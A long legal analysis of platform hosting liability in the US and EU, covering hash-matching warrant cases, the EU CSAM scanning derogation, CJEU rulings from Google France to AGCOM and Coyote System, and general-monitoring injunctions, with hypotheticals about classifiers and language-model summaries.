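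The two 2026 rulings also rest on different evidence about the software. In *Brillhart*, the testimony described the simplest kind of hash, and Newsom cited an estimate that two different files have about a one in nine quintillion chance of sharing the same hash. In *Lowers*, a Google employee stated that the company's system finds "exact or very similar" images, which sounds more like perceptual hashing, where mistakes are more likely. The government had offered no evidence of how often the system was wrong, and Thacker refused to use the accuracy figures that other courts had accepted.

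She also noted that nothing in the record showed how reliably Google's reviewers identified abuse images in the first place. This matters for a host's knowledge too, because a perfect match to a picture that a reviewer misjudged would repeat the mistake.

Lowers won the argument but gained nothing from it. Google had matched 156 files in his account, its reviewers had opened 31, and a detective opened three of the others without a warrant. But the police found the evidence for his conviction months later, after several further steps that included his consent to a search of his phone and laptop. Thacker held that this evidence was too weakly linked to the illegal search to be excluded.

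None of these rulings decides when a host must report. A match could give Google actual knowledge of an apparent offence, and so require it to tell NCMEC, even if the police would still need a warrant to see the picture. Similarly, someone who recognises a parcel of drugs by its markings can know enough to call the police without opening it.

However, the rulings affect what hosts might do with their flags. In the circuits that require a warrant, a report is more immediately useful to the police if an employee has opened the file, and that employee then certainly knows what it shows. Newsom left open whether a search with no human involvement at any stage would count, so his reasoning does not clearly extend to a new picture that only a classifier has flagged.

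### The EU's permission to scan private messages

American hosts may scan if they choose. In the European Union, the ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of communications, so messaging services have needed an exception to scan. A temporary exception allowed messaging, webmail and internet telephone services to look for child sexual abuse voluntarily under certain conditions.

That exception lapsed on 3 April 2026 after talks on extending it failed, as Digital Watch's *EU interim ePrivacy derogation for voluntary CSAM detection expires* reports. For more than three months, providers had no specific EU legal basis for these scans. It would have been hard to blame a service for missing an abuse image then, because it had no clear right to look for one.

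The EU then restored the exception. The European Parliament adopted amendments on 9 July, and member states completed their approval on 23 July, according to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026). The new rules run until 3 April 2028, and scanning remains voluntary.

CADE Project's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse* explains that Parliament's amendments exclude messages protected by end-to-end encryption. WhatsApp and Signal therefore fall outside the scheme. The EU institutions are still negotiating a permanent law, and the permission to scan will lapse in April 2028 unless they agree on one or extend the exception again.

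## YouTube at the EU Court of Justice: when checking counts as knowing

Hosts in the EU need no special exception to check the videos and listings they show to the public, but they are concerned about whether they will lose the hosting exemption by checking. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) has dealt with this question since 2010, mostly in disputes involving Google. In July 2026 it held that Google gained knowledge of what was on a YouTube creator's channels by reviewing them, even if software did the reviewing.

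### The neutral role

Google's AdWords service let businesses choose which search terms would bring up their advertisements. Some sellers of imitation Louis Vuitton goods chose "Vuitton" together with words such as "imitation" and "copy". Vuitton argued that a service like AdWords could not use the hosting exemption.

In *Google France* (2010), the CJEU added a condition that does not appear in the hosting exemption itself. Before asking what a host knew about illegal content, a court must ask whether the host's role was neutral, meaning that its conduct was "merely technical, automatic and passive" and gave it neither knowledge of the content nor control over it. A host that played an active role cannot use the exemption for that content.

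The Court left the French courts to apply this test to AdWords but gave them some guidance. Google did not lose its neutrality merely by charging for the service or by using software to match an advertiser's keyword with a user's search. Any part Google played in writing the advertisements or choosing the keywords would be relevant.

A year later, in *L'Oréal v eBay*, the CJEU applied the test to a marketplace. eBay could store sellers' offers, set its terms, take a fee and give customers general information without taking an active role. But if it improved the presentation of particular offers or promoted them, it was no longer neutral between seller and buyer and lost the exemption for those offers. A court would apply the diligent-business test to what eBay knew only if eBay had stayed neutral.

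The order of the questions matters because a neutral host that learns of an illegal listing can keep its exemption by removing the listing quickly, but an active host cannot.

The neutrality condition has a weak basis in the text. The Court took it from recital 42 of the e-Commerce Directive's preamble, which describes services that transmit information, or store it temporarily "for the sole purpose of making the transmission more efficient". That sounds more like an internet access provider than a site that keeps videos for years. Wilman notes that Niilo Jääskinen, the advocate general who advised the Court in *eBay*, strongly criticised the approach. Wilman reads the judgments as allowing a host to be active to some extent. He points out that the word "passive" does not appear in *eBay*, and he finds few clear rules in the case law.

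### Tools that look for illegal content

By the time YouTube's case reached the Court, the company was running content-recognition software. Frank Peterson, a music producer, had sued over recordings that users had uploaded to YouTube. The Court heard his case together with one brought by the publisher Elsevier against Cyando, whose service Uploaded stored files and gave each uploader a download link to share. Elsevier said that 90 to 96% of the files available on Uploaded were illegal. Cyando said that only 1.1% of the files people accessed were protected by copyright.

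In *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), the CJEU held that looking for infringing videos does not make a host's role active. YouTube's software could easily have counted against it, because analysing users' videos is hardly passive and gives the company some information about them. But the court reasoned that treating such checks as active would deny the liability exemption to hosts that had taken steps to fight infringement.

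The Court also confirmed that general knowledge of piracy is not enough. One reason, as in *Viacom*, is that a host can remove only items it can identify. The illegality must also be "specifically established or readily identifiable". The DSA's preamble later adopted the Court's view that indexing, search and recommendations do not by themselves give a host specific knowledge.

Under the copyright rules at issue, however, a large video host ran a greater legal risk without detection tools than with them. The Court held that a platform can itself infringe copyright by "communicating" works to the public. One way it does so is by failing to adopt the technical measures expected of a reasonably diligent operator when it knows, or has reason to know, that users generally infringe copyright on the platform. A platform that infringes in this way also loses the hosting exemption. The Court counted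 the reporting button and recognition software in YouTube's favour.

### Article 7 and what a host finds

*YouTube and Cyando* was about copyright, so hosts could still worry that looking for fraud or hate speech would make them active. Under Article 7 of the DSA, which covers every kind of illegal content, a host does not lose the exemption "solely because" it checks for such content diligently and in good faith or takes steps to comply with the law.

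Under recital 22 in the preamble, a host can gain knowledge through its own investigations, as the CJEU had already held in *eBay*. Despite the apparent conflict, this is compatible with that protection because Article 7 protects the host's neutral role, while recital 22 concerns what the host knows about a particular item.

Suppose a social network scans a million posts, and a moderator confirms that one of them advertises forged passports. Under Article 7, the scan alone does not make the network's role active for any of the posts. But the network now knows about the advertisement. If it removes the post quickly, it keeps its exemption for all million posts. If it leaves the post online, it loses the exemption for that post only.

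The word "solely" limits the protection, because a host can still lose its neutrality for another reason, such as promoting the post. Under the preamble, diligent hosts that use automated tools should take reasonable measures to keep errors as low as possible. A host that left a crude classifier running for years might find it hard to show diligence.

### The gambling videos

Italy has banned all gambling advertising since 2018. The ban applies to both advertisers and the owners of sites that carry their advertisements, and the minimum fine is €50,000 per infringement.

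A content creator called Spike promoted gambling websites on five YouTube channels. His channels also invited viewers of any age to send in videos of their own winnings, according to the English text of the judgment in kanzlei.biz's *EuGH* (2026). Spike could show the biggest wins, and the viewers who sent them received a payment. On 19 July 2022 AGCOM, the Italian communications regulator, fined Google Ireland €750,000 and ordered it to remove 630 videos and any similar ones. Google deleted the 630 videos and challenged the decision.

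A regional court ruled for Google because it considered YouTube a host. AGCOM appealed to Italy's Council of State, which referred two questions to the Court of Justice. One was whether the e-Commerce Directive applied, since it does not cover gambling. The Court held that the directive excludes gambling advertisements but not their storage, because hosting such a video is no different from hosting any other. The Court still had to decide whether Google could use the exemption.

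Google's difficulty was that Spike belonged to the YouTube Partner Programme, which gives creators a share of the revenue from advertisements shown before their videos. Google also collects payments from a channel's subscribers and pays the creator. To join, a creator needs a minimum number of subscribers and hours of viewing, and Google reviews the channel, though not every video on it. It looks at the main theme, the most viewed or newest videos, and metadata such as titles and descriptions.

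Google argued that it was a passive host and had not known that the videos were illegal. It added that it had no individually negotiated contract with Spike, because creators join the programme by accepting standard terms (Szpunar, 2025, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*).

In *AGCOM v Google Ireland*, decided on 16 July 2026, the Court treated knowledge and control as separate grounds, either of which makes a host's role active, and based its holding against Google on knowledge. A month earlier, in *Coyote System*, it had held that a service can control content through an algorithm without knowing what the content is.

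According to the reasoning reproduced on kanzlei.biz, a host stays neutral if it comes across an illegal video by chance or hears about one from someone else. If such knowledge made a host active, the rule that lets it keep the exemption by removing the video would be pointless. Tools for detecting illegal videos do not make a host active either. But AGCOM only had to show that Google's activity gave it knowledge of the "essential content" that a user had uploaded, not of everything on YouTube. The Court held that the partner review gave Google this knowledge, "whether automated or carried out by natural persons".

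In the Court's view, Google could not reasonably have been unaware that the channels were mainly about gambling and contained illegal advertisements. The CJEU's press release, *Multimedia platforms* (2026), explains that the Italian court must still verify this. If that court confirms it, Google cannot use the exemption, even though it deleted the videos. Italian law would then determine whether the fine stands.

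### What Google knew about Spike's channels

Google had looked at only a selection of the videos on each channel, yet the Court described it as having specific knowledge of the essential content of a whole set. This is much less demanding than the American approach in *Viacom*, where even an internal report naming *South Park* did not show knowledge of a particular clip. If a reviewer samples the ten most popular of a channel's 200 videos and eight of them promote casinos, then on the Court's reasoning in *AGCOM* the host would know what the channel is essentially about, without having looked at the other 190.

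The Court also required less knowledge of the law. Under *YouTube and Cyando*, a neutral host loses its exemption only if it knows of a specific illegal item or is aware of facts that reveal one. A host becomes active if it knows the content, even if it doesn't know that the content is illegal. This made little practical difference in Spike's case, because anyone who knew about the Italian ban and knew that the videos advertised gambling to Italian viewers also knew that the videos were illegal.

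The difference would matter for the post about Ms Novak. Suppose her accuser runs a cookery channel that passed a partner review in which the reviewer saw only recipes, and he then says in a video about risotto that she stole €40,000. Read literally, the Court's final answer removes the exemption for this video too, because the host had a revenue-sharing agreement with the creator and had examined the channel. The host would then depend on national libel law for its defence, even if it deleted the video within an hour of her complaint.

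A narrower reading is more convincing, in which the host plays an active role only for content that its review would have revealed. In *eBay*, the CJEU removed the exemption only for the offers that eBay had promoted, and in *AGCOM* it stressed that Google could hardly have missed the gambling. The host would therefore keep the exemption for the accusation in the risotto video.

Under either reading, platforms have an awkward incentive not to review content. The Court's answer relies on revenue sharing combined with a review of content, and its earlier judgments make clear that earning money does not by itself end a host's neutrality. A platform might therefore admit creators on subscriber numbers alone, without looking at their videos. It would pay more people like Spike, yet have a better argument that its role was neutral, at least on the question of knowledge. Large platforms will probably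 keep reviewing channels because advertisers dislike appearing beside unknown content, but smaller ones might not.

### One model, three purposes

The Court contrasted the partner review with the "standard checks which are applied without distinction to all videos" on YouTube. The partner review was an additional check that also assessed originality and quality, and Google shared advertising revenue only with creators who passed it. The two kinds of review were easy to tell apart in Spike's case, but they would be much harder to separate if a host had a language model read every upload once and used the result for both.

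Suppose the network's model processes a new video and generates this summary: "The speaker recommends an online casino to Italian viewers and offers them a discount code. Lively and original. Unsuitable for family brands." The safety team's software uses the summary to look for illegal content, the advertising system uses it to choose advertisements, and the recommendation system uses it to rank the video.

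| Feature | Partner review | Standard checks | Model's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers every upload | No | Yes | Yes |
| Assesses quality and originality | Yes | Apparently not | Yes |
| Decides who shares revenue | Yes | No | Only if the host uses it for that |

If the network used the summary only for safety, Article 7 and *YouTube and Cyando* would protect its neutral role. That protection is less certain if the network also used the summary to rank videos. The CJEU held in 2021 that recommending videos does not give a host specific knowledge of illegal ones, but a court could still find that the host controls them. Using the summary for advertising would be even harder to defend as neutral, because the software accepted in *Google France* matched keywords, while this model has described what the video is about, as a partner reviewer would.

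A court could treat anything the network does to every upload as a standard check. This fits the words "without distinction", but it would let Google avoid the ruling in *AGCOM* by giving every channel on YouTube the partner review. Google would then be less exposed to liability for its users' videos even though it knew more about them.

Another approach would ask whether the host had a commercial purpose. The network would then become active for every upload once its advertising system used the summaries, even for uploads by people who had never earned anything from them. Most platforms funded by advertising would lose the exemption, and nothing in *AGCOM* suggests that the Court intended this. The network could also respond by running the same model twice, once for safety and once for advertising, and keeping the outputs apart, which would double its costs without changing the information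 its systems had.

The test that fits best is probably whether the host used what it learned about a user's content to decide whether to go into business with that user. The network would then become active for Spike's channels when it consulted the summaries and let him into its partner programme, but it would stay neutral towards an unpaid user who had posted the same video. Identical summaries would have different legal effects because neutrality has always depended partly on the host's relationship with its user. In *eBay*, for example, the Court objected to a marketplace helping a seller to win over buyers.

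Even if the network stayed neutral, it would still have to remove any video once it was aware that the video was illegal. A diligent host that read the summary of the casino video should recognise it as an illegal advertisement, since the Italian ban has no exception for discount codes or a lively presentation.

### Does an unread flag give a host knowledge?

Suppose the summary of the casino video stays in the network's log, and no employee or other program reads it. Under German law, as Gellert and Wolters describe it, only a human being can know something for a company, so the network would remain unaware of the advertisement. That position is hard to defend as a general rule of EU law after *AGCOM*, because the Court accepted that an automated examination can give a company "specific knowledge".

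In *The hosting defence*, the solicitors Cowper-Coles and Mountain (2026) draw from the ruling the broad lesson that a platform cannot keep the exemption merely because software carried out its review. If the platform chose the criteria and decided what would happen to the content, a court may attribute the software's processing to the platform. They also advise that a team reviewing a creator for a partnership must promptly report any sign of illegality to the platform's compliance staff, because the team's knowledge effectively becomes the platform's.

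There is good reason to read *AGCOM* more narrowly. Google examined Spike's channels to make a decision and used the result. Attributing to a company an examination it relied on is different from attributing to it a log entry that nobody used. The Court was also deciding whether Google's role was neutral. It did not decide when a neutral host becomes aware of a particular illegal video, which is the question an unread flag raises.

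The strongest authority for counting the flag as awareness is still *eBay*. The CJEU held there that the rule covers every situation in which a host becomes aware "in one way or another" of facts that reveal illegality, and it mentioned the host's own investigations. Wilman's reading of awareness as constructive knowledge also supports this view. A defender of the network would answer that a company does not "become aware" of a log entry until somebody or something reads it.

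Law professor Martin Husovec explains in *Fair Moderation Process* (2024) that a notice gives a host knowledge only of the item it identifies, but if the host uncovers other illegal items while examining the notice, it must act on those too. He adds that it may be difficult in practice to prove how much the host learned. An automated system makes this easier to prove because its log can show exactly what it extracted from each video and when. If the network's model checked a reported video and recorded three more casino advertisements on the same channel, the network could hardly deny that the record existed.

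The history of the notice rule also suggests how courts might treat flags. The European Commission first proposed that any notice containing all the required elements would automatically give the host knowledge. As Husovec recounts, this conflicted with the Court's case law, and several member states insisted on the stricter diligent-host test that Article 16 now contains. It would be strange if a host's own software could give it knowledge more easily than a victim's complaint could. On that logic, a score of 0.8 would not be enough by itself, whatever threshold the host had chosen, though a summary that mentioned the casino, the Italian audience and the discount code might well be.

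That test would protect hosts in most libel disputes. Husovec gives the example of a restaurant review that one side calls true and the other false. If the host cannot tell who is right even after receiving a notice, it can keep its exemption without acting. A machine's summary of the same review would give it no better reason to act.

Legal scholar Aleksandra Kuczerawy identified a risk of voluntary monitoring that Article 7 does not remove. She imagined a moderator trained to look for one kind of illegality who watches a video and misses another. A court might still find that the host knew, or should have known, about what the moderator missed. If the moderator is a classifier that detects only nudity, the host can reasonably answer that the classifier records nothing about gambling. The host loses that answer if it uses a language model that summarises everything in a video, because the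 summary would include the casino even if the network had asked only about nudity.

The judgments also do not show how Article 7 will affect such a case. As Cowper-Coles and Mountain point out, the events in *AGCOM* took place before the DSA applied, so the Court interpreted the e-Commerce Directive. The United Kingdom still has regulations based on that directive and has not adopted the DSA's replacement rules. A British court does not have to follow *AGCOM*, but the two solicitors think it might find the ruling persuasive because it builds on pre-Brexit case law.

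## Coyote System: control by algorithm

Google's problem in *AGCOM* was what it had learned by reviewing Spike's channels. A month earlier, in *Coyote System*, the CJEU had described how a host could lose the hosting exemption without learning anything about its users' content. That case concerned a driving app, but the reasoning may extend to any social network that ranks its users' posts.

### A map made from users' reports

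Coyote System, a French company, runs an app that uses reports from drivers to warn other drivers about accidents, traffic jams and police checks. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar delivered on 18 September 2025* (Szpunar, 2025) describes how the app works. A driver who passes a police check presses the icon for that type of event and can add a message or a photograph. The app immediately shows the report to other users. An algorithm then merges overlapping reports and deletes those that enough users have disputed. Coyote's staff do not check what the reports say.

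French law allows the authorities to order operators of such apps to hide reports near a police check for alcohol, drugs or people wanted for serious offences. An order lasts at most two hours for alcohol and drug tests and 12 hours for other checks. It can cover roads up to 2 km from the check in a built-up area and up to 10 km elsewhere. The authorities do not tell the operator the reason for the check. An operator that disobeys risks two years' imprisonment and a €30,000 fine.

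Coyote asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to annul the decree that put these rules into effect. Among other things, it argued that the rules breached the ban on general monitoring, then in Article 15 of the e-Commerce Directive and now in Article 8 of the DSA. Coyote said it would have to read its users' messages to know which ones to hide. The Conseil d'État asked the CJEU about Article 15, apparently assuming that Coyote was a host. Article 15 protects only hosts and certain other intermediaries, so the CJEU examined that assumption too.

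The Court gave judgment on 16 June 2026 as a Grand Chamber of 15 judges. In a case joined to Coyote's, it also held that France may, on certain conditions, order pornographic websites established in other member states to verify their users' ages.

### Knowledge or control

The Court began with the neutrality condition it had drawn from recital 42 of the directive. A neutral host must have neither knowledge of the content nor control over it, so having either disqualifies a host. The CJEU's *Monthly Case Law Digest June 2026* (2026) summarises the ruling as holding that the two conditions are "alternative and independent of each other".

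*Google France* and *eBay* had already referred to knowledge "or" control, but the Court treated the two together as signs of an active role and did not have to decide whether control alone was enough.

Coyote's best defence was that software processed the reports and nobody at the company read them, since a neutral host's conduct is supposed to be "merely technical, automatic and passive". The Court answered that a provider that controls stored information loses the exemption even if, because software processes the information, the provider "does not become aware of" it, so an automatic process is not necessarily passive.

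A provider can control content it never looks at by using an algorithm to decide in advance when that content will appear, even if nobody at the company promotes, changes or deletes a particular item. Similarly, an editor who told the printer to put the angriest reader's letter on the front page every day would control the front page without reading any letters.

*Derogations from the principle of supervision in the home Member State* (García Vidal, 2026) explains that, under the Court's ruling, a provider stays neutral if its algorithm only categorises and indexes information to make it easier to find. The provider gains control if its algorithm determines which information "is or is not broadcast", on what terms and in what "order of priority", and does so for the benefit of the provider or its service. The service then no longer consists of storing information for users, so it does not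 count as hosting.

The Court left the Conseil d'État to decide whether Coyote is a host. It added that Article 15 would not prevent the French ban even if Coyote were one, because each order concerns specified roads and hours, and the app can hide the reports automatically without anyone learning what they say. Coyote's objection about monitoring would therefore have failed even without the ruling on control.

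### The Advocate General's narrower route

Maciej Szpunar, the advocate general who advised the Court, had also concluded that Coyote could not use the exemption, but his reasoning would not have excluded most social networks from it.

Szpunar's main argument was that Coyote does not pass on what its users post. Someone who uploads a video to YouTube wants others to see that video, whereas Coyote's algorithm combines drivers' reports into a single picture of the traffic, which Szpunar called a new "information layer". If forty drivers report the same police check, the others need to see only one warning, and it no longer belongs to any of the forty. The algorithm can also remove a report that its author wanted to keep. Szpunar accepted that the first report of an event appears just as the driver sent it, but he thought this stage alone gave an incomplete picture of the service.

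In case the Court disagreed, he also argued that Coyote controls the reports. Through its programming, Coyote decides how much information it needs to confirm or remove a report, and it may also decide how far to trust each user. But in Szpunar's view, a service does not lose the exemption solely because its software indexes content and recommends some of it, provided that the software does not remove or hide the rest.

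He cited two earlier opinions that treated ranking software leniently. In *Google France*, Advocate General Poiares Maduro considered Google's search results neutral because their order depended on relevance to the search terms, and Google had no interest in any particular site. In *YouTube and Cyando*, Advocate General Saugmandsgaard Øe thought that YouTube's software controlled how results were displayed but not the content of the videos.

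The Court's formula is harder to reconcile with either opinion. An "order of priority" concerns how items are displayed, and an algorithm can serve a service's interests without favouring any particular item. The two approaches would probably treat common services as follows.

| Service | Szpunar's Opinion | The Court's formula, read literally |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud drive that lists a user's own files | Neutral | Neutral |
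| Search tool that helps users find posts | Neutral | Neutral if it only improves access |
| Feed that shows the newest posts first | Neutral | Probably neutral |
| Feed ranked by how likely users are to react | Neutral if it hides nothing | Probably in control |
| Map that merges users' reports | In control | Probably in control |

### When the host's knowledge stops mattering

Suppose the network ranks posts by how likely each user is to react, and the accusation against Ms Novak makes people angry. In a similar example from *The Algorithm, Singular* (Hof, 2026), a feed shows a false accusation to 100,000 people instead of forty. On the traditional view, the network can delete the post after a complaint and owe the victim nothing for having already shown it to people.

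If the feed gives the network control over the post, the network has no exemption, even if it deleted the post within an hour, the classifier gave the post a low score, nobody opened the flag, or no software could have detected the lie. These facts become irrelevant to the exemption, just as knowledge became irrelevant in *Stratton Oakmont* once the judge had decided that Prodigy was a publisher.

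This result has some merit. A test based on control does not reward a company for keeping its staff away from its own logs, as a test based on knowledge does. It also puts the risk on the company that chose how the feed works. Markus Sullivan, an in-house technology lawyer quoted by PPC Land, commented that operators "cannot have the cake" of protection for neutrality while using their discretion over what to promote.

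But losing the exemption does not make the network liable. *When Hosting Becomes Doing* (Baneke, Wolters and Ciusca, 2026) notes that liability still has to come from some other law, which for Ms Novak might be Dutch libel law. The subtitle of the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Member States may require age verification for users of pornographic websites* (2026), therefore goes too far in stating that providers "are liable for the content and information they control".

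The network's knowledge might matter again at that point, because a national law could excuse a company that had no reason to suspect a libel, as the English statute in *Godfrey v Demon* did. Ms Novak's lawyer would then want the network's logs as evidence that its classifier had flagged the post. Each country could set its own test, whereas the exemption is meant to give hosts the same protection throughout the EU.

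A provider that controls content also loses the protection of Article 15, EU law's ban on general monitoring. If ranking posts puts the network in that category, the ban would no longer stop a member state from requiring it to scan every post for libel. Other limits would remain. Under the same judgment, for instance, a state acting against a service established elsewhere in the EU must normally target that particular service and keep the measure proportionate.

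### Does every ranked feed lose the exemption?

Michael FitzGerald thinks the judgment could have that effect. In *Zombie Formalism in Luxembourg* (2026), he writes that, taken on its face, it "eviscerates" Europe's counterpart to Section 230. A Chinese adaptation of his article, Huxiu's *欧盟法院一纸判决，互联网平台的“免责金牌”碎了* (2026), adds that the Court passed over Szpunar's narrower reasoning and set a general rule in the judgment's last 19 paragraphs without a convincing explanation. It warns that platforms may respond by blocking too much.

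The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, similarly warns of collateral damage to freedom of expression (Schmon, 2026, *New EU Court of Justice Ruling on Platform Liability*). Like the bookseller in *Smith v. California*, a network that risked liability as soon as its feed displayed a post would be safest showing only what it had checked. Checking the post about Ms Novak would mean examining her client's accounts, so a cautious network would show no accusations of theft, including true ones.

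The broad reading is also hard to reconcile with the DSA's preamble, under which recommending posts does not by itself give a host specific knowledge of them. The two do not formally contradict each other, because the preamble is about knowledge and *Coyote System* is about control. But a court considers what a host knew only if the host was neutral. If recommending posts ended a host's neutrality, the preamble's assurance would not help the hosts that recommend posts. Szpunar made much the same argument about *YouTube and Cyando*, where the Court had discussed what YouTube knew even though YouTube recommended videos.

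*AGCOM* also offers some support for a narrower reading. If YouTube's ranking already gave Google control of every video, the Court would have had little need to ask what Google learned from its partner review. This is only an inference, because the Italian court asked about the partner programme and not the ranking.

Several law firms read the judgment as leaving room for ordinary ranking. In *Algorithmic control over user uploads can remove hosting safe harbour* (2026), Simkins stresses that the Court did not say every use of an algorithm removes the exemption, and expects courts to look closely at how each system works. Dreyfus, in *Online platform liability and algorithms* (2026), treats the degree of control the algorithm gives the platform as decisive. Both readings are sensible, but a network could not use either to determine in advance whether its feed keeps the exemption. SCL's *CJEU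 clarifies limits of platform neutrality and cross-border regulation* is less reassuring because it concludes that ranking, prioritisation and content optimisation can all amount to control.

A network might argue that the phrase "is or is not broadcast" sets a firmer limit, because its algorithm only orders posts and a patient user could scroll to all of them. This reading would bring the judgment close to Szpunar's view. But if the accounts a user follows publish 1,000 posts a day and the user reads 50, moving a post from 20th place to 900th hides it about as effectively as deleting it.

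The requirement that the algorithm serve the operator's "own interest or that of its service" is another possible limit. If this meant an interest in particular items, as in Poiares Maduro's opinion, a feed that ranked everyone's posts by the same criteria would remain neutral, while a marketplace that pushed its own products to the top would not. But Coyote has no obvious stake in which road a police check is on, so on this reading its app would probably be neutral too, and the Court's discussion of preset algorithms would have little to do with the case before it. In the ordinary sense of the words, though, a feed that keeps people scrolling so that they see more advertisements does serve the interest of its service.

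A network might also argue that it predetermined nothing, because its ranking model learned from users' behaviour and no engineer chose to promote the post about Ms Novak. The Singapore court in *Quoine* confined its reasoning to programs that do only what the programmer specified. The network's argument seems weaker here, because it chose what the model should maximise and the CJEU does not require it to have foreseen the result for any one post.

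### Filters and demotion

Read literally, the Court's formula covers moderation as well as recommendation, because a filter also determines which posts users see. Hof argues that control must mean more than influence over what appears. *YouTube and Cyando* and Article 7 of the DSA support him when the host is looking for illegal content.

Article 7 less clearly protects a filter that enforces the network's own rules against lawful posts. Platforms rarely cite illegality when they remove posts, and some of their rules exist to satisfy advertisers. An algorithm that removes lawful nudity for that reason determines, in the interest of the service, what users see. It would be odd if this made the network responsible for a libel in another post, and a court could avoid that result by finding control only over the items an algorithm promotes.

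That solution would follow *eBay*, where the marketplace lost the exemption only for the offers it had promoted. The network would be active when its feed promoted the accusation against Ms Novak to 100,000 people, but neutral when someone found the same post on its author's profile page. The Third Circuit made a similar distinction in *Anderson v. TikTok* between recommending a video and supplying it in response to a search. This solution would still expose large networks to many claims, and it is hard to reconcile with the CJEU's statement that a service in control is not hosting at all. But it would at least preserve the exemption for storage, search and direct links.

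Demoting a post is harder to classify. Suppose the classifier gives the post about Ms Novak a score of 0.8 and the feed therefore shows it to fewer people. The network has used its scan to reduce the harm but has also decided the post's order of priority. Article 7 refers to measures for detecting, identifying and removing illegal content or disabling access to it, and a demoted post is still accessible. If a court treated demotion as control, the network would have a reason to delete doubtful posts or leave them where they were instead of demoting them.

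### The same question under the DSA

The judgment interprets the e-Commerce Directive, whose hosting rules the DSA has since replaced. Baneke and colleagues consider the judgment relevant to the DSA because the DSA largely kept those rules. Graham Smith, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, predicted that differences in the wording of the DSA's preamble would lead to new cases before the Court, according to PPC Land's *EU court rules states can force age checks on foreign porn sites*.

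The DSA's preamble describes a neutral provider's processing as "technical and automatic" and drops the word "passive". It still denies the exemption to a provider whose active role gives it "knowledge of, or control over" the information, such as information developed under the provider's own editorial responsibility. A network could argue from this example that control under the DSA means something close to authorship. A claimant would reply that the preamble keeps the "or" on which *Coyote System* depends.

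The structure of the DSA gives the network a better argument. The regulation defines an online platform as a kind of hosting service, and Article 27 requires online platforms to explain the main criteria their recommendation systems use. If ranking posts stopped a service from being a host, platforms with ranked feeds would escape both the rules on ranked feeds and the duty to accept notices under Article 16, which the legislators can't have intended.

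A court could respond by giving "hosting" two meanings. The network would have the duties of a hosting service but lose the liability exemption for content it controls. The DSA makes this easier than the directive did, because it defines hosting in a separate article from the exemption. Even then, Baneke and colleagues see a tension with the duties of very large platforms, which must assess and reduce the risks their services create. A platform can reduce these risks by changing what its feed promotes, but doing so makes it look less neutral. Article 7 helps somewhat, because it also protects steps a host takes to comply with the law.

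A court in Frankfurt has already drawn on *Coyote System* in a case about fake advertising. Penfrat (2026) noted on Mastodon that the court named Mastodon and Bluesky as examples when explaining why platforms with chronological feeds are better protected. Bluesky also lets its users choose ranked feeds built by other people. Hof points out that the CJEU had a particular kind of platform in mind, and its formula works best where one company stores the posts, writes the algorithm and benefits from the result. If a Bluesky user picks a stranger's feed and it puts the accusation against Ms Novak at the top, the stranger has set the order of priority, but a separate company stores the post.

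## Orders to find copies: Glawischnig-Piesczek and Künast

A court can order even an exempt host to take a post down, but anyone who saved the post can upload it again. If Ms Novak won such an order and the accusation reappeared at a new address, she would want the network to find it without waiting for another complaint. The network's software would have to scan everybody's posts to do that, and EU law limits how far a court can require such scanning.

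### The ban on general monitoring

Article 15 of the e-Commerce Directive forbade member states to impose a general obligation on hosts to monitor what they store or to look actively for signs of illegal activity. Article 8 of the DSA repeats the ban in almost the same words. The ban binds states, including their courts, but leaves hosts free to scan. The directive's preamble added that the ban did not cover monitoring obligations "in a specific case", without defining that phrase.

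The CJEU applied the ban on general monitoring to a social network in *SABAM v. Netlog* (2012). SABAM, a Belgian society that collects royalties for composers and other authors, wanted a court to make Netlog stop its users from sharing works in SABAM's catalogue, with a penalty of €1,000 for each day of delay. Netlog objected that it could comply only by filtering everything, and the CJEU agreed that this would be general monitoring. The filter would have had to check nearly every file from every user, indefinitely and at Netlog's expense, for works that included some not yet written.

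The Court also relied on fundamental rights. A complicated, costly and permanent system would interfere too much with Netlog's freedom to run its business. It would also process users' personal data and might block lawful uploads, because it might not distinguish them adequately from unlawful ones. The argument about cost is weaker now that large hosts run such systems by choice, but the risk to licensed uploads remains.

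### An insult to an Austrian politician

In April 2016 a Facebook user shared a news article about the Austrian Greens' support for a minimum income for refugees. Facebook automatically displayed a photograph of Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, who led the party in parliament. The user added a comment calling her a "lousy traitor" and a "corrupt oaf" and her party fascist. In July she asked Facebook to delete the comment, and she sued when it did not.

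A court in Vienna found the comment unlawful and ordered Facebook to stop publishing Glawischnig-Piesczek's photograph alongside the same words or words with an equivalent meaning. On appeal, another Vienna court kept the order for identical posts, but applied it to equivalent posts only if someone had brought them to Facebook's attention. Austria's Supreme Court then asked the CJEU how far such an order could go.

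In *Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook Ireland Limited* (2019), the CJEU allowed orders covering identical posts by any user. It also allowed orders covering equivalent posts, on three conditions (CJEU press release, 2019). The message must be essentially unchanged, the post must contain elements specified in the order, and any differences in wording must not require the host to make "an independent assessment" of the content. The host can then rely on automated search tools. EU law also allows a court to make the order apply worldwide, within the limits of international law.

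The specified elements keep the search narrow. The law firm Reed Smith (2019) gives the victim's name as an example. Maciej Szpunar, who was also the advocate general in *Coyote System*, had proposed a tighter limit, under which Facebook would search for equivalent posts only among those by the original poster. Facebook would then not have searched other users' posts for equivalent meaning, but the limit would have done little for a victim whose attackers copied one another.

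Facebook has to search everyone's posts to find even one copy of a statement, so under the ruling, whether monitoring is general depends on what the host searches for rather than how many posts it searches. This makes sense for a single order. But if 50,000 people obtained orders, Facebook would be searching for a catalogue of forbidden statements, much as SABAM had wanted Netlog to search for a catalogue of songs, except that a court would have examined each statement first.

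### What is an independent assessment?

The Court treated a host's independent assessment and an automated search as alternatives. That was natural in 2019, when software could match a picture or find a name near an insult, but a post that needed much interpretation usually went to a moderator. A language model can now compare the meaning of two posts, and a host can also ask it whether either is unlawful.

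An order might prohibit the accusation against Ms Novak and name her, the theft and the sum. The table compares a simple search for "Novak", "stole" and "€40,000" with the judgment each new post requires.

| New post | Simple search | Judgment needed |
|---|---|---|
| "Ms Novak stole €40,000 from a client" | Found | None |
| "Novak pocketed a client's forty grand" | Missed | Is this the same accusation? |
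| "Ms Novak never stole €40,000, a court has ruled" | Found by mistake | Is the author repeating the accusation or denying it? |
| "Ask the accountant on Mill Street where her client's money went" | Missed | Whom does the author mean? |
| "Ms Novak cheated her landlord too" | Missed | Is the new accusation true? |

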